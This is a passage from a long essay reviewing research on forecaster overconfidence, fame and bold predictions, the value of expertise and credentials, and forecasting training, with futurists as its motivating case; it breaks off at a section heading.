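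In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) tested overconfidence more directly, using a later IARPA tournament. Before forecasting, volunteers took a true-or-false quiz on current world affairs and rated their confidence in each answer. Their overconfidence was their average confidence minus the share of answers they got right. The main analysis of the first season covered 326 people who then made at least five forecasts on 188 questions in 2018.

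On the quiz, 39% of the forecasters were overconfident, 41% were well calibrated and 20% were underconfident. The researchers then tried to predict each person's forecasting accuracy from quiz overconfidence, intelligence, thinking style, political knowledge, education, age and gender. All seven explained 14% of the differences in accuracy. Education, intelligence and thinking style accounted for most of that, so overconfidence can have added little.

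This is probably the fairest of these tests, because it measured confidence first and took account of what people knew. It is not decisive, because the quiz was an unreliable measure of political knowledge. The overconfidence scores based on the quiz are probably unreliable too, which would hide part of any real link between overconfidence and accuracy. Unlike in Tetlock's results, better-educated people in this more mixed group forecast more accurately.

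### Identifying good forecasters by their record

Past accuracy predicts future accuracy better than any of these traits. In the Good Judgment Project, Mellers and colleagues took the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters on the first 25 questions to close and followed them through the remaining 174. The early leaders stayed ahead for two years, by more than half a standard deviation on average. That would be very unlikely if success were mostly luck.

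The project used this stability to choose its superforecasters, generalists selected for accuracy. After the first year, it put the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) note that the project selected people on one measure, their rank at the end of a season that lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions. The ranking included no test of confidence, style or credentials, although everyone had needed a degree to enter.

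A shorter track record can also help predict accuracy. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu found that traits were useful predictors at the start, but past performance, which included how often people made forecasts, outweighed them once 20 questions had resolved. After 80 questions, a model that combined traits with past results explained 57% of the differences in accuracy between people when its scores adjusted for the difficulty and timing of each forecast, and 34% when it used simpler scores. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, likewise call past accuracy the best predictor of future accuracy.

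When a futurist has no scored record, researchers have to rely on weaker signs of forecasting skill. *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (2021), a conference talk, lists reasoning ability, calibration, logically consistent probabilities and revising beliefs in small steps. A critic can check some of these long before the predicted technology is due, for example by looking at whether a futurist's probabilities contradict each other or whether they moved sensibly after new evidence.

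### When more confidence would help

Discounting every confident forecast would be a mistake, because some forecasts are not confident enough. On Himmelstein's quiz, for example, 20% of volunteers were underconfident, so advice to sound less sure would have made their answers worse.

Averages of many forecasts are also often too cautious. Moore and colleagues cite work from the Good Judgment Project showing that averaged probabilities can become more accurate when researchers push them towards 0% or 100%. Suppose three people start at 50%, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies moving to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Their average is 70%, but someone with all three pieces of evidence could multiply the odds, (7/3)³ ≈ 12.7 to 1, and should say about 93%. If all three people had got their evidence from the same article, 70% would be right. The size of the correction therefore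 depends on how much their information overlaps, and each person alone should still say 70%.

Averaging also removes much of the error in hedgehogs' forecasts. In Tetlock's study, the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of all the foxes'. The hedgehogs' average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat only about 70% of individual foxes. Hedgehogs with opposing big ideas make extreme mistakes in opposite directions, and these partly cancel. Overconfidence is therefore less likely to mislead a reader who consults ten futurists with different theories than one who follows a single futurist.

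Considering more possibilities did not always help either. Tetlock asked some experts to divide questions into many detailed scenarios. For whether Canada would break up, the scenarios covered different election results, referendum results and economic conditions. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the totals averaged 1.58, and 2.09 for foxes. Even after Tetlock rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1, foxes were no more accurate than hedgehogs, because they had given too much weight to unlikely scenarios that hedgehogs had mostly dismissed.

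### From politics next year to technology decades ahead

These results come from political and economic questions that resolved within five years, and mostly within one. The research organisation Rethink Priorities points out that we don't yet know whether people who are good at short-term forecasts are also good at long-term ones. Some evidence suggests that skill carries over from one topic to another, which makes it plausible that it also carries over to longer periods.

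Tetlock and colleagues ran a small study of longer-range forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, experts estimated the chance that particular countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 they also forecast changes to national borders. The last forecasts came due in 2022. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster with time. So forecasts 25 years ahead can have some value, at least on some subjects. But the study did not test whether more confident forecasters did worse. Tetlock and colleagues also list other limitations, including small samples, a crude measure of expertise, a flawed probability scale and too little time for the forecasters to think.

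The questions were also easier to approach than most questions about transformative technology. Tetlock and colleagues chose variables that change slowly and have historical base rates, with change in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. A forecaster can count how many countries have acquired nuclear weapons or changed their borders, but there are no past arrivals of human-level AI or molecular nanotechnology to count. Without a base rate, it's harder to tell what probability would be suitably modest, and calling an outcome "unlikely" may be as overconfident as calling it "certain".

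Long-range forecasts are also prone to an error that one-year questions barely test. Tetlock and colleagues cite earlier findings that people underestimate how quickly risks add up over time. For example, if an event has a constant 10% chance in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A forecaster who is well calibrated about next year could therefore be far too sure that a technology will not arrive within her lifetime.

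Tetlock also said in the Wharton interview that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. If he is right, short tournaments favour forecasters who bet on things staying the same, and futurists who confidently predict great changes would tend to do badly in them. Over thirty years, however, betting on little change could lead to bad scores, and those futurists might do better than cautious forecasters.

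Moore and colleagues warn against extending their results from scored volunteers to public experts. Their forecasters knew that clear outcomes would settle every question, and had less to gain from bold claims than experts who appear in the media or sell books. Futurists usually work without those checks, so the Good Judgment Project's two-point overconfidence probably underestimates theirs. Tetlock's 20% for long-term forecasts by specialists may be closer, but even those forecasts reached only about five years ahead.

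## Does fame select for overconfident forecasters?

The futurists we hear about are a small and unrepresentative share of the people who forecast. If sounding certain or making extreme predictions helps people become known, famous futurists will be more overconfident than forecasters in general. The evidence suggests both help, at least when audiences can't easily check who was right.

### When audiences reward certainty

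In three experiments reported in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), the psychologists Paul Price and Eric Stone had college students compare two fictional financial advisers who gave the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was fairly well calibrated, while the other gave more extreme probabilities and was overconfident. According to Wake Forest University's press release, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), the advisers judged 24 stocks and got the same number right. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one.

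The students also thought that the overconfident adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, that he had been right more often. Price and Stone call the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is more often correct the confidence heuristic. The assumption is often sensible, because confidence and accuracy tend to be correlated, though sometimes only weakly. It fails when advisers sound surer than their knowledge justifies.

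Audiences can learn to distrust confident advisers who are wrong if they see the results. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from photographs with the help of a fictional adviser. Some advisers were 95% sure on average and others 30% sure. Participants learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs, and each adviser was either right about all five or wrong about all five. Advisers who had been confident and wrong got low ratings for credibility. In a second study, the researchers withheld the results or charged for them, and confident advisers were influential whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in buying data on an adviser's performance when the adviser was more confident.

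Futurists usually work under the conditions of the second study, since their audiences may wait decades to find out whether a prediction was right. Checking old predictions also takes effort, and people impressed by a futurist's certainty may be the least likely to do it.

Even so, futurists can admit uncertainty without losing credibility. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants for *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018). People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range, a numerical probability or a statement that one outcome was more likely than another. When they had to choose, they were more likely to pick an adviser who gave uncertain advice than one who sounded certain. The one exception, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was that people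 disliked it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably". In later experiments, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that putting a confidence interval around an estimate generally made people more likely to follow it, though the increase was not always statistically significant.

These results are hard to reconcile fully with Price and Stone's, whose advisers also gave numerical probabilities. Perhaps people accept uncertainty in a forecast but treat the more extreme of two probabilities as a sign that the forecaster knows more. The audience matters too. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones. But in Price and Stone's third experiment, students who enjoyed effortful thinking seemed to like the extreme adviser more.

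Much of the selection may happen before the public hears anyone. In a radio interview for WNYC Studios, Tetlock said that hedgehogs, the experts with one big idea, give better sound bites because they are more likely to make unequivocal predictions, while foxes fill their speech with "but" and "however". Producers also like to set an entertaining liberal hedgehog against an entertaining conservative one. So a futurist who says "30%" might keep the audience's trust, but producers might still invite someone more quotable instead.

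### Who gets the credit for calling a rare event

Forecasters can also become famous by predicting something hardly anyone else expected. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that such a success can be a sign of poor judgment. They support this with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments, and professional forecasts of interest rates and inflation from the *Wall Street Journal*.

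The model depends on how forecasters react to evidence. Extreme outcomes are rare, so people who use all the available information seldom predict them, as NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains, while people who overreact to a striking signal predict them more often. Suppose inflation averages 3% and typically strays from that by one percentage point, and each forecaster sees a private signal that is also typically off by one point. A signal of 5% justifies a forecast of only 4%, halfway between the signal and the average. Forecasters who overreact by predicting exactly what their signal shows have twice the average squared error. But when inflation does reach 5%, half of them will have predicted at least 5%, compared with about 2% of the careful forecasters (assuming normally distributed errors).

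The newspaper data fit this pattern. Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, reports that the analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of unusual outcomes (six) had the worst overall record. His forecasts were off by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other experts. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, came closest in the final period by predicting high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. He credited a visit to a Californian manufacturer who couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the previous two periods, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

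The most accurate forecasters stayed close to the consensus, but their accuracy does not necessarily show good judgment, because someone who copied the average would also score well without telling readers anything new. The evidence is also thin. A reviewer on the website Daily Speculations objected that the data cover only mid-2002 to mid-2005 and the test relied on an unfamiliar measure.

*Forecaster Overconfidence and Market Survey Performance*, a larger study by Deaves, Lei and Schröder, supports part of the finding. It analysed more than 20,000 forecasts of the German stock market, collected in a monthly survey from 2003 to 2010. Forecasters whose predictions varied most were less accurate, even though someone with perfect foresight would also make widely varying predictions about a volatile market. Forecasters who gave narrower 90% ranges were more accurate on average, so some of their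 extra confidence was justified. But the ranges given by the least accurate third of forecasters contained the truth less often than those given by the most accurate third.

A made-up example shows how strongly a rare success can favour reckless forecasters. Suppose an economic boom comes in 5% of years, and half of all forecasters are bold and half careful. Bold forecasters predict a boom in 30% of years, chosen at random. Careful ones predict a boom in 10% of the years when one is coming and in 1% of the others. Over 2,000 years, 100 of them with booms, one forecaster of each kind would on average do as follows:

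| Forecaster | Booms correctly called | False alarms | Total calls | Share of calls that come true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 30 | 570 | 600 | 5% |
| Careful | 10 | 19 | 29 | 34% |

In any given boom, 30% of the bold forecasters and 10% of the careful ones predicted it, so if the two groups are equal in size, 75% of those who were right are bold. A bold forecaster's next prediction of a boom is uninformative, because it comes true 5% of the time, which is also how often booms occur in general. A careful forecaster's prediction raises the probability of a boom from 5% to about 34%.

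A second success does not make a forecaster less likely to be bold. If each year's calls are independent, 90% of the people who called two particular booms are bold, because 0.30² is nine times 0.10². False alarms are much more informative. Suppose someone called the only boom in twenty years and predicted none in the other nineteen. This person has a less than 1% chance of being bold, because a bold forecaster would almost never go nineteen years without a false alarm.

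The example assumes that even careful forecasters miss nine booms in ten. If they called half of them, only 37.5% of the people who called a given boom would be bold, and a success would count in a forecaster's favour. Denrell's claim that successful bold predictions don't signal competence "at all" is therefore too strong as a general rule. It is most plausible for events that hardly anyone can foresee, which are also the events that make a forecaster look like a prophet. One striking success is weak evidence of skill if we don't also know the forecaster's misses.

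Luck alone produces some perfect records when enough people make predictions. In *What we can learn from Paul the octopus*, Gardner discusses an octopus celebrated for its World Cup predictions and notes that the chance of calling eight coin tosses in a row is one in 256. Among a thousand people guessing at random, about four would get all eight right.

Public attention makes the problem worse because it comes mainly after disasters and surprises. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) observes that after the financial crisis of 2007–08, people credited the economists who had predicted it with superior forecasting ability. The paper simulates 10,000 outcomes to show the effect of judging forecasters this way. A forecaster who used all the available information was off by 0.64 on average, while an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each of those forecasts was off by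 2.51. On the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist's average error was smaller, at 1.16 compared with 1.35.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that a forecaster who warns of catastrophe gains a great deal if one occurs, but nobody checks the warning if none does. Forecasters who expect this have a reason to exaggerate.

Tetlock made a similar observation about political experts in the WNYC interview. He said hedgehogs would account for more than their share of the most far-sighted predictions of the past fifty years, but their "batting averages" are worse than those of foxes. His example was Winston Churchill, who warned against Nazi Germany as early as 1933, when more sophisticated politicians disagreed. Churchill also fiercely opposed self-government for India and once compared Gandhi to Hitler. According to Tetlock, Churchill judged both men by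 the same idea, the threat they posed to the British Empire.

### How reputations survive wrong forecasts

A bold forecaster who is usually wrong should eventually lose the reputation that one success brought. Several practices can prevent this, whether or not they intend to mislead anyone.

Vague wording makes a prediction hard to prove wrong. Dan Luu graded well-known futurists in an online essay and found the predictions of John Naisbitt, who forecast trends from newspapers, too vague to score. Vagueness also lets admirers later interpret a prediction as correct. Some people credit the designer Buckminster Fuller with predicting Bitcoin because he spoke in an interview of a future accounting system for wealth based on energy, and mining bitcoins uses energy. Luu read the interview and found that Fuller had described something quite different, in which wealth could only increase, because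 energy cannot be destroyed.

Some forecasters also make many predictions and mention only the hits. Luu writes that poor predictors often promote their next set of predictions by citing a few old ones that came true, or that sound vaguely like something that did. Someone who publishes 200 predictions, each with a 10% chance of coming true, can expect about 20 successes, which is enough to fill a chapter of their next book without mentioning the 180 or so failures.

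Futurists can also postpone their forecasts. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that, within ten years, medical progress would add more than a year to human life expectancy every year. By 2016, according to Luu, he expected this by 2029, so his deadline had slipped 18 years in 15 years. Someone who repeats a ten-year forecast every ten years will eventually be right if the event ever happens. If it happens in year 45, the first four forecasts will have been wrong, but people will remember the fifth. Tetlock notes that hedgehogs often belong to political or theoretical movements whose members help them with excuses such as "it will happen soon".

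A forecaster can honestly change a date, since new evidence ought to change forecasts. It becomes a problem when the forecaster leaves the failed date out of the record or keeps using the method that produced it. The more accurate predictors in Luu's essay tended to learn from their errors.

### What selection does to the link between confidence and error

Selection by fame can do more than fill the bookshops with overconfident people. It can also create a link between confidence and error that doesn't exist among forecasters at large. Suppose there are 400 forecasters, and confidence has nothing to do with accuracy:

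| Kind of forecaster | Number | Number who become famous |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and accurate | 100 | 20 |
| Confident and inaccurate | 100 | 10 |
| Cautious and accurate | 100 | 10 |
| Cautious and inaccurate | 100 | 1 |

In this example, half of the confident forecasters and half of the cautious ones are accurate. But among the famous, 20 of the 30 confident forecasters are accurate (67%), compared with 10 of the 11 cautious ones (91%). This is because inaccurate forecasters almost never become famous unless they are confident. A critic who studied only famous futurists would conclude that confident forecasters are less accurate, but would be wrong to apply that conclusion to an unknown engineer who sounds sure of herself.

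Selection does not always have this effect. If the numbers who became famous were 25, 5, 5 and 1, then 83% of both the confident and the cautious famous forecasters would be accurate, and no link would appear. None of these studies measured which pattern better fits futurists. Fame also cannot explain the German stock market results, because that survey included hundreds of ordinary professionals, and those with extreme predictions still did worse.

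Fame may also change how people forecast. Houck's *Evaluating the Rationality of the Forecasts of The Wall Street Journal’s Panel* describes Lamont's 2002 finding that economic forecasters often moved further from the consensus as they became older and more established. Mitchell and Pearce's *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (2004) cites work suggesting that professionals may have incentives to make more extreme forecasts than they would if only accuracy mattered. Denrell, by contrast, chose the *Wall Street Journal* data because he thought those forecasters had no incentive to be optimistic. If established forecasters do become bolder, some famous futurists may have been well calibrated when they became famous and overconfident afterwards. Comparing their forecasts from before and after would help separate this effect from selection.

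## Do degrees and subject knowledge improve forecasts?

Some knowledge of a subject usually improves forecasts about it, but researchers have found little further gain from advanced degrees, seniority or long experience. The evidence is mixed on whether untrained people are more overconfident than specialists, as critics of futurists tend to assume.

### The case that a little expertise is enough

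Armstrong (1980), in *The Seer-Sucker Theory*, argued that expertise beyond a minimal level, which people can reach quickly and easily, is of little value in forecasting change. He advised hiring the cheapest expert. The title refers to his claim that "suckers" will pay for seers however much evidence shows that seers do not exist.

One of the studies he reviewed illustrates what he meant by a minimal level. Psychologists with doctorates, trainee psychologists and undergraduates listened to ten-minute interviews with three clients, then predicted how each client would fill out personality tests. The psychologists with doctorates did no better than the trainees, but both groups beat the undergraduates. In another study, 12 health professionals predicted how long 379 mental patients would stay in hospital. They were right 63% to 86% of the time, and the more experienced professionals were no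 more accurate. A third study, of predictions in nine opinion polls from 1959 to 1971, found that people with more schooling were no better at forecasting change.

Much of this evidence is about judging patients or picking stocks, and may not apply well to forecasts about technology. Armstrong cites a *Wall Street Journal* editor, famous for his forecasts, who predicted 90 changes in the stock market and got 45 right. But stocks are unusually hard to predict, because their prices tend to already reflect any public information that could help.

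The evidence closest to futurism is slightly more favorable to experts. George Wise examined 1,556 predictions about technology, society, politics and the economy published in the United States between 1890 and 1940. According to Armstrong, people with experience in the relevant field seemed to do slightly better than outsiders. These were real public predictions, but the forecasters chose what to predict, so one group may have chosen easier questions than the other.

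Colin Camerer and Eric Johnson reached a similar view in a 1991 review, *The process-performance paradox in expert judgment*. According to a summary by Hambrick (1998), they concluded that in some fields training improves prediction but professional experience does not. Radiologists, for example, were no better than advanced medical students at detecting lesions in abnormal lungs. Simple statistical formulas often predicted more accurately than the experts.

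Camerer and Johnson blamed the way experts combine information. A formula gives each fact a fixed weight and adds up the results. Experts tend to use rules in which one fact matters only in combination with another, such as "consider applicants who have both good grades and good test scores". Such rules fit easily into a story about cause and effect, and many are possible, since even six facts can form 15 pairs. An expert can therefore usually find a rule that explains a surprising case, and may then apply it to cases where it doesn't hold.

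### When expertise should help

Experts are good at some kinds of prediction. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgment, while Gary Klein had studied the successes of people such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that skilled intuition needs an environment regular enough to offer reliable cues, and enough practice to learn those cues. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. They could spot some life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler write that a clear consensus on this view has emerged in their field since the 1990s, despite the apparent disagreement between sceptics and admirers of experts.

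Expertise can also vary by task within one profession. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail, and auditors may be good at judging accounts receivable but bad at judging signs of fraud.

People who make long-range technology forecasts have almost no chance to learn from results. Someone who starts making thirty-year forecasts at 35 will be 65 when the first ones come due. Whether there is enough regularity to learn from depends on the question. The costs of many technologies fall at a fairly steady rate as production grows, but no comparable pattern helps predict when somebody will first build a working molecular assembler. A chemist who can judge whether a proposed assembler could work may therefore still be poor at predicting when it will exist.

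In Tetlock's study, the people who forecast about as well as the specialists were mostly experts in other fields, and undergraduates did far worse. Kahneman and Klein rely on this study when they call long-term forecasting of large historical developments "simply impossible", but their statement that its experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers is misleading.

Their two conditions also apply to intuition, which not every forecast relies on. An engineer who uses physics to calculate how much fuel a rocket needs to reach orbit doesn't need to have watched a thousand launches. The lack of feedback is a good reason to distrust a specialist's hunch about a date, but a weaker reason to ignore her calculations.

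### Specialists against trend lines

Energy technology provides one of the few direct tests of specialists' technology forecasts. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checks specialists' cost forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. It also calculates what four simple models would have forecast from the data available at the time of the specialists' forecasts. Some used Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Others used a version of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year.

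The specialists and the models each gave ranges meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true cost, and the models' ranges contained it much more often. According to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, the models' central forecasts were also closer to the true cost for five of the six technologies. For costs in 2030, the specialists generally gave narrower ranges than the models, so their overprecision may continue.

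Both specialists and models underestimated progress, the opposite of the error critics usually accuse futurists of making. Their central cost forecasts for 2019 were too high for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that government policy and market forces had sped up progress across the energy sector. If so, the six technologies are not independent tests, and an enthusiast who expected all of them to become cheap would have looked like a good forecaster because of conditions that might not hold in another decade. The forecasts also covered ten years at most. The researchers warn against concluding that models are better than specialists in most cases.

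The study included no laypeople, so it cannot show whether specialists know more about future costs than the public does. Models also need data, and for new technologies there may be none. Specialists are then often the only source of information, and their forecasts need wide margins. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, note that reviews of past forecasts often find experts seriously overconfident, with true values falling outside their ranges too often.

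Forecasts may be more accurate if specialists describe a technology they know instead of predicting its costs directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method of this kind that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components are and how much each one has to be customised for its site. They then used the past record of similar technologies to turn these ratings into a rate of cost decline. For onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

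### Social scientists against the public

Igor Grossmann and many colleagues ran a similar test in the social sciences, with members of the public as a comparison group, and reported it in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023). Teams of social scientists received past data on measures such as life satisfaction, political polarisation, racial bias and the mood of social media posts, and forecast each month of the following year. In the first tournament, 86 teams made 359 forecasts. In the second, six months later, 120 teams made 546, and teams from the first could update their answers.

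On average, the scientists were no more accurate than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. They also failed to beat simple baselines, such as the historical average or a straight line through past data. The comparison with the public is slightly unfair to the scientists, because combining many people's forecasts cancels out much of the individual error. Failing to beat the baselines reflects worse on them, because anyone could have calculated those in a spreadsheet from the data the scientists were given.

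Among the scientists, those with expertise in the topic they were forecasting were more accurate, as were those who used simpler models and based their forecasts on past data. So a doctorate in psychology may be a poor guide to how well someone forecasts political polarisation, while research on polarisation itself may help. *Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists’ accuracy in predicting societal change* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2023) describes four other studies by Grossmann and colleagues, prompted by psychologists' media appearances early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The psychologists often made predictions outside their own area, and the studies suggest that psychologists predict societal change no better than laypeople.

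### Specialists against skilled generalists

Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, found no good evidence that superforecasters, generalists selected for their accuracy, beat experts, though many people believe they do. They looked for every study that could support this belief and found surprisingly few. They were 99% confident that top forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that they beat simple models. Some of the studies comparing them with experts used too few experts for a reliable average, and in others the experts were not aiming solely at accuracy. The best study found that forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one study, an unpublished extension of earlier work, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better.

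The best-known claim is that superforecasters beat American intelligence analysts, who had access to classified information, by 30%. Leech and Yagudin traced it to a study by Goldstein and colleagues, which compared a prediction market, where analysts traded on the outcomes of events, with the most accurate of the Good Judgment Project's methods for combining forecasts. That method gave more weight to people with better records, then pushed the combined probability towards 0% or 100%. It drew on the project's ordinary forecasters as well as its superforecasters, so the study did not compare superforecasters alone with analysts.

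Part of the 30% therefore came from the statistical method used to combine the forecasts. When the project's forecasters also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts, and their simple average was notably worse than the analysts' market. The analysts may not have been forecasting in their own specialties. One commenter on the review pointed out that an expert on the Horn of Africa could have been trading on the price of the rouble. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, replied that it has no data comparing the accuracy of individual superforecasters and individual analysts.

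Practised generalists have sometimes beaten specialists. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* cites evidence that forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, outperformed experts in infectious disease modelling on several questions about the pandemic. But the success of such generalists is weak evidence about self-taught futurists, because the generalists have practised on scored questions, and the Good Judgment Project accepted only people with degrees.

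### Are untrained people more overconfident?

The belief that ignorant people are especially sure of themselves comes largely from Justin Kruger and David Dunning's *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). They tested students on humour, grammar and logic, and asked them to estimate how they had done compared with others. On average, students in the bottom quarter did better than about 12% of the others but thought they had done better than about 62%. Kruger and Dunning argued that people who lack a skill also can't recognise good work. Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar, for example, can't see her own mistakes.

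Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller objected in 2002 that two ordinary effects could produce the same pattern. The first is that people tend to think they are better than average. The second is regression to the mean. Any group chosen for low scores on one test includes people who were unlucky that day and would tend to score closer to average on a second test. Their estimates look inflated even if they know their usual ability well.

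As an extreme example of such effects, suppose a hundred people take a test and all guess that they ranked at the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, whose average percentile is about 12.5, overestimate their rank by more than 50 points, while the top quarter, who average about 87.5, underestimate theirs by more than 20. The weakest students look overconfident and the strongest look modest, even though no one has more insight into their own performance than anyone else.

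The objection probably explains much of the pattern, but perhaps not all. In a larger study published in 2021, Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths found that low scorers were also worse at judging whether their individual answers were right. But these studies compare people by their scores on a test they have just taken, not by their training, and they measure overplacement, not overprecision.

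*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* reports a survey from April 2020 in which 140 British experts and 2,086 laypeople forecast four quantities, giving ranges they were 75% sure of. A well-calibrated person's ranges would contain three of the four true values on average. The experts' ranges contained 1.8 on average, and laypeople's contained fewer, even among those who were good with numbers. People without training were therefore more overprecise on these questions, though the experts were also far from well calibrated. In other studies, however, Tetlock's experts were most overconfident on long-term questions in their own fields, and IT professionals' ranges missed about as often as students' did.

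People who have learned a little about a subject may be worse calibrated than people who have learned nothing. In *Overconfidence Among Beginners* (2018), Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning had people learn to diagnose invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms that were only partly reliable, and told them after each case whether they were right. Participants were not overconfident at first, but after a few cases their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy, because they had built elaborate theories on very little evidence. Later cases corrected some of these theories, and confidence levelled off for a time while accuracy slowly improved. Surveys of financial knowledge showed a similar pattern over people's lives, with young adults' confidence rising faster than their knowledge.

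These beginners became overconfident even though they saw the right answer after every case. A futurist who has read three books on nanotechnology gets no such feedback, so his confidence might stay too high for longer. The same could happen to a chemist who starts forecasting the economy, since her doctorate gave her no practice at that.

Feeling like an expert can also lead people to claim knowledge they don't have. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Stavroula Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning (2015) asked people to rate their knowledge of personal finance and then their familiarity with a list of financial terms. Some of the terms, such as "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit", were invented. People who rated their knowledge highly were more likely to claim to know the invented terms, even when the researchers controlled for their actual knowledge. Warning people that some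 items on such lists were fictitious did not remove the link. In the last experiment, an easy geography quiz made people feel more knowledgeable, and they then claimed to know more places that do not exist.

That experiment suggests that feeling knowledgeable is part of the cause. A degree, years of private reading or an admiring audience can all produce that feeling. Kahneman and Klein add that people feel sure when their information fits together, even if it is flimsy and repetitive. People who learned a subject from a few like-minded writers may be prone to this, as may specialists whose colleagues all belong to one school of thought.

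### What a credential adds to knowledge

A degree is useful evidence of subject knowledge when a reader knows nothing else about a forecaster. If 90% of people with a degree in a field have a working knowledge of it, compared with 20% of those who write about it without one, a degree makes that knowledge much more likely. But once a self-taught writer has shown that knowledge, for example by finding real errors in technical papers, the lack of a degree is no longer a reason to doubt it. The degree would then matter only if graduates forecast better than equally knowledgeable people without one.

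Specialists who work in a field might forecast better because they hear about results before publication and colleagues catch some of their mistakes. But other factors, such as a career that depends on the success of one approach, may make their forecasts worse.

The best available evidence is indirect. In *Predicting experimental results*, DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academic experts to forecast how 15 treatments, including payments and other incentives, would affect people's effort at a task. The experts were more accurate than undergraduates, business students and an online sample, but no better at ranking the treatments from most to least effective. Experts with higher academic rank, more citations, a more relevant field or more experience of the setting were no more accurate than other experts. DellaVigna and Pope also used measures of effort, confidence and demonstrated ability to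 select the most promising non-experts, who outperformed the experts on forecasts not used to select them.

So rank and reputation did not improve forecasts among people who already knew the subject, much as years of education made no significant difference among Tetlock's experts. But nearly all the experts in both studies were highly educated, so the results don't show how well knowledgeable people without a degree would forecast. The other comparisons don't show this either, because the energy specialists and Grossmann's social scientists had both credentials and knowledge, while most members of the public had neither. The complaint about futurists' missing degrees depends on how self-taught people compare with equally knowledgeable graduates, which none of these studies tested.

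## Do training in forecasting and formal methods improve forecasts?

Short courses in forecasting improve political forecasts that resolve within months. In randomised experiments, people who took a course of an hour or less had 6% to 12% lower Brier scores than people who did not. The evidence on technology forecasts, some made decades ahead, comes from checking old forecasts against what happened. It favours forecasts based on trends over those based on expert opinion, but it can't show that the method caused the difference in accuracy.

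Critics who want futurists to have more "formal discipline" may mean this kind of training rather than a degree. It teaches people to start from how often similar things have happened, state probabilities, and learn from the results. A self-taught futurist can learn these methods, which even a professor may never have learned.

### What the course taught

The Good Judgment Project, which won the IARPA tournament, wrote its own training course and revised it every year. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes all four versions. The later versions taught ten principles, six about probability and four about politics.

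The first step was to find a comparison class, a group of similar cases, and count how often the event happened among them. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with the American intelligence reports of 2002 that Iraq very probably had weapons of mass destruction. Of 194 countries, only 8 (about 4%) had nuclear weapons or were suspected of having them. Counting chemical and biological weapons as well raises the figure to 13%, and counting only countries in the Middle East raises it to 17%. Chang and colleagues found no record that the analysts had considered such figures. Other evidence can outweigh a low base rate if it is strong enough. To get from 17% to 90%, an analyst would need evidence about 45 times as likely to appear if Iraq had the weapons as if it did not.

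Forecasters then looked for information about the particular case and used statistical models where these existed. In the early versions, they also averaged estimates from several sources, such as polls, models and expert panels. After that, they were to revise their probabilities as news arrived, in proportion to the strength of the evidence. Once a question had closed, they reviewed their mistakes. The last of the six principles was to choose which questions deserved the most effort.

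Forecasters were also warned about common errors, including overconfidence, and took short quizzes to check their understanding. The four political principles, added in the third year, were to consider who holds power, how institutions usually behave, what other people think and what accidents could happen.

### What the experiments found

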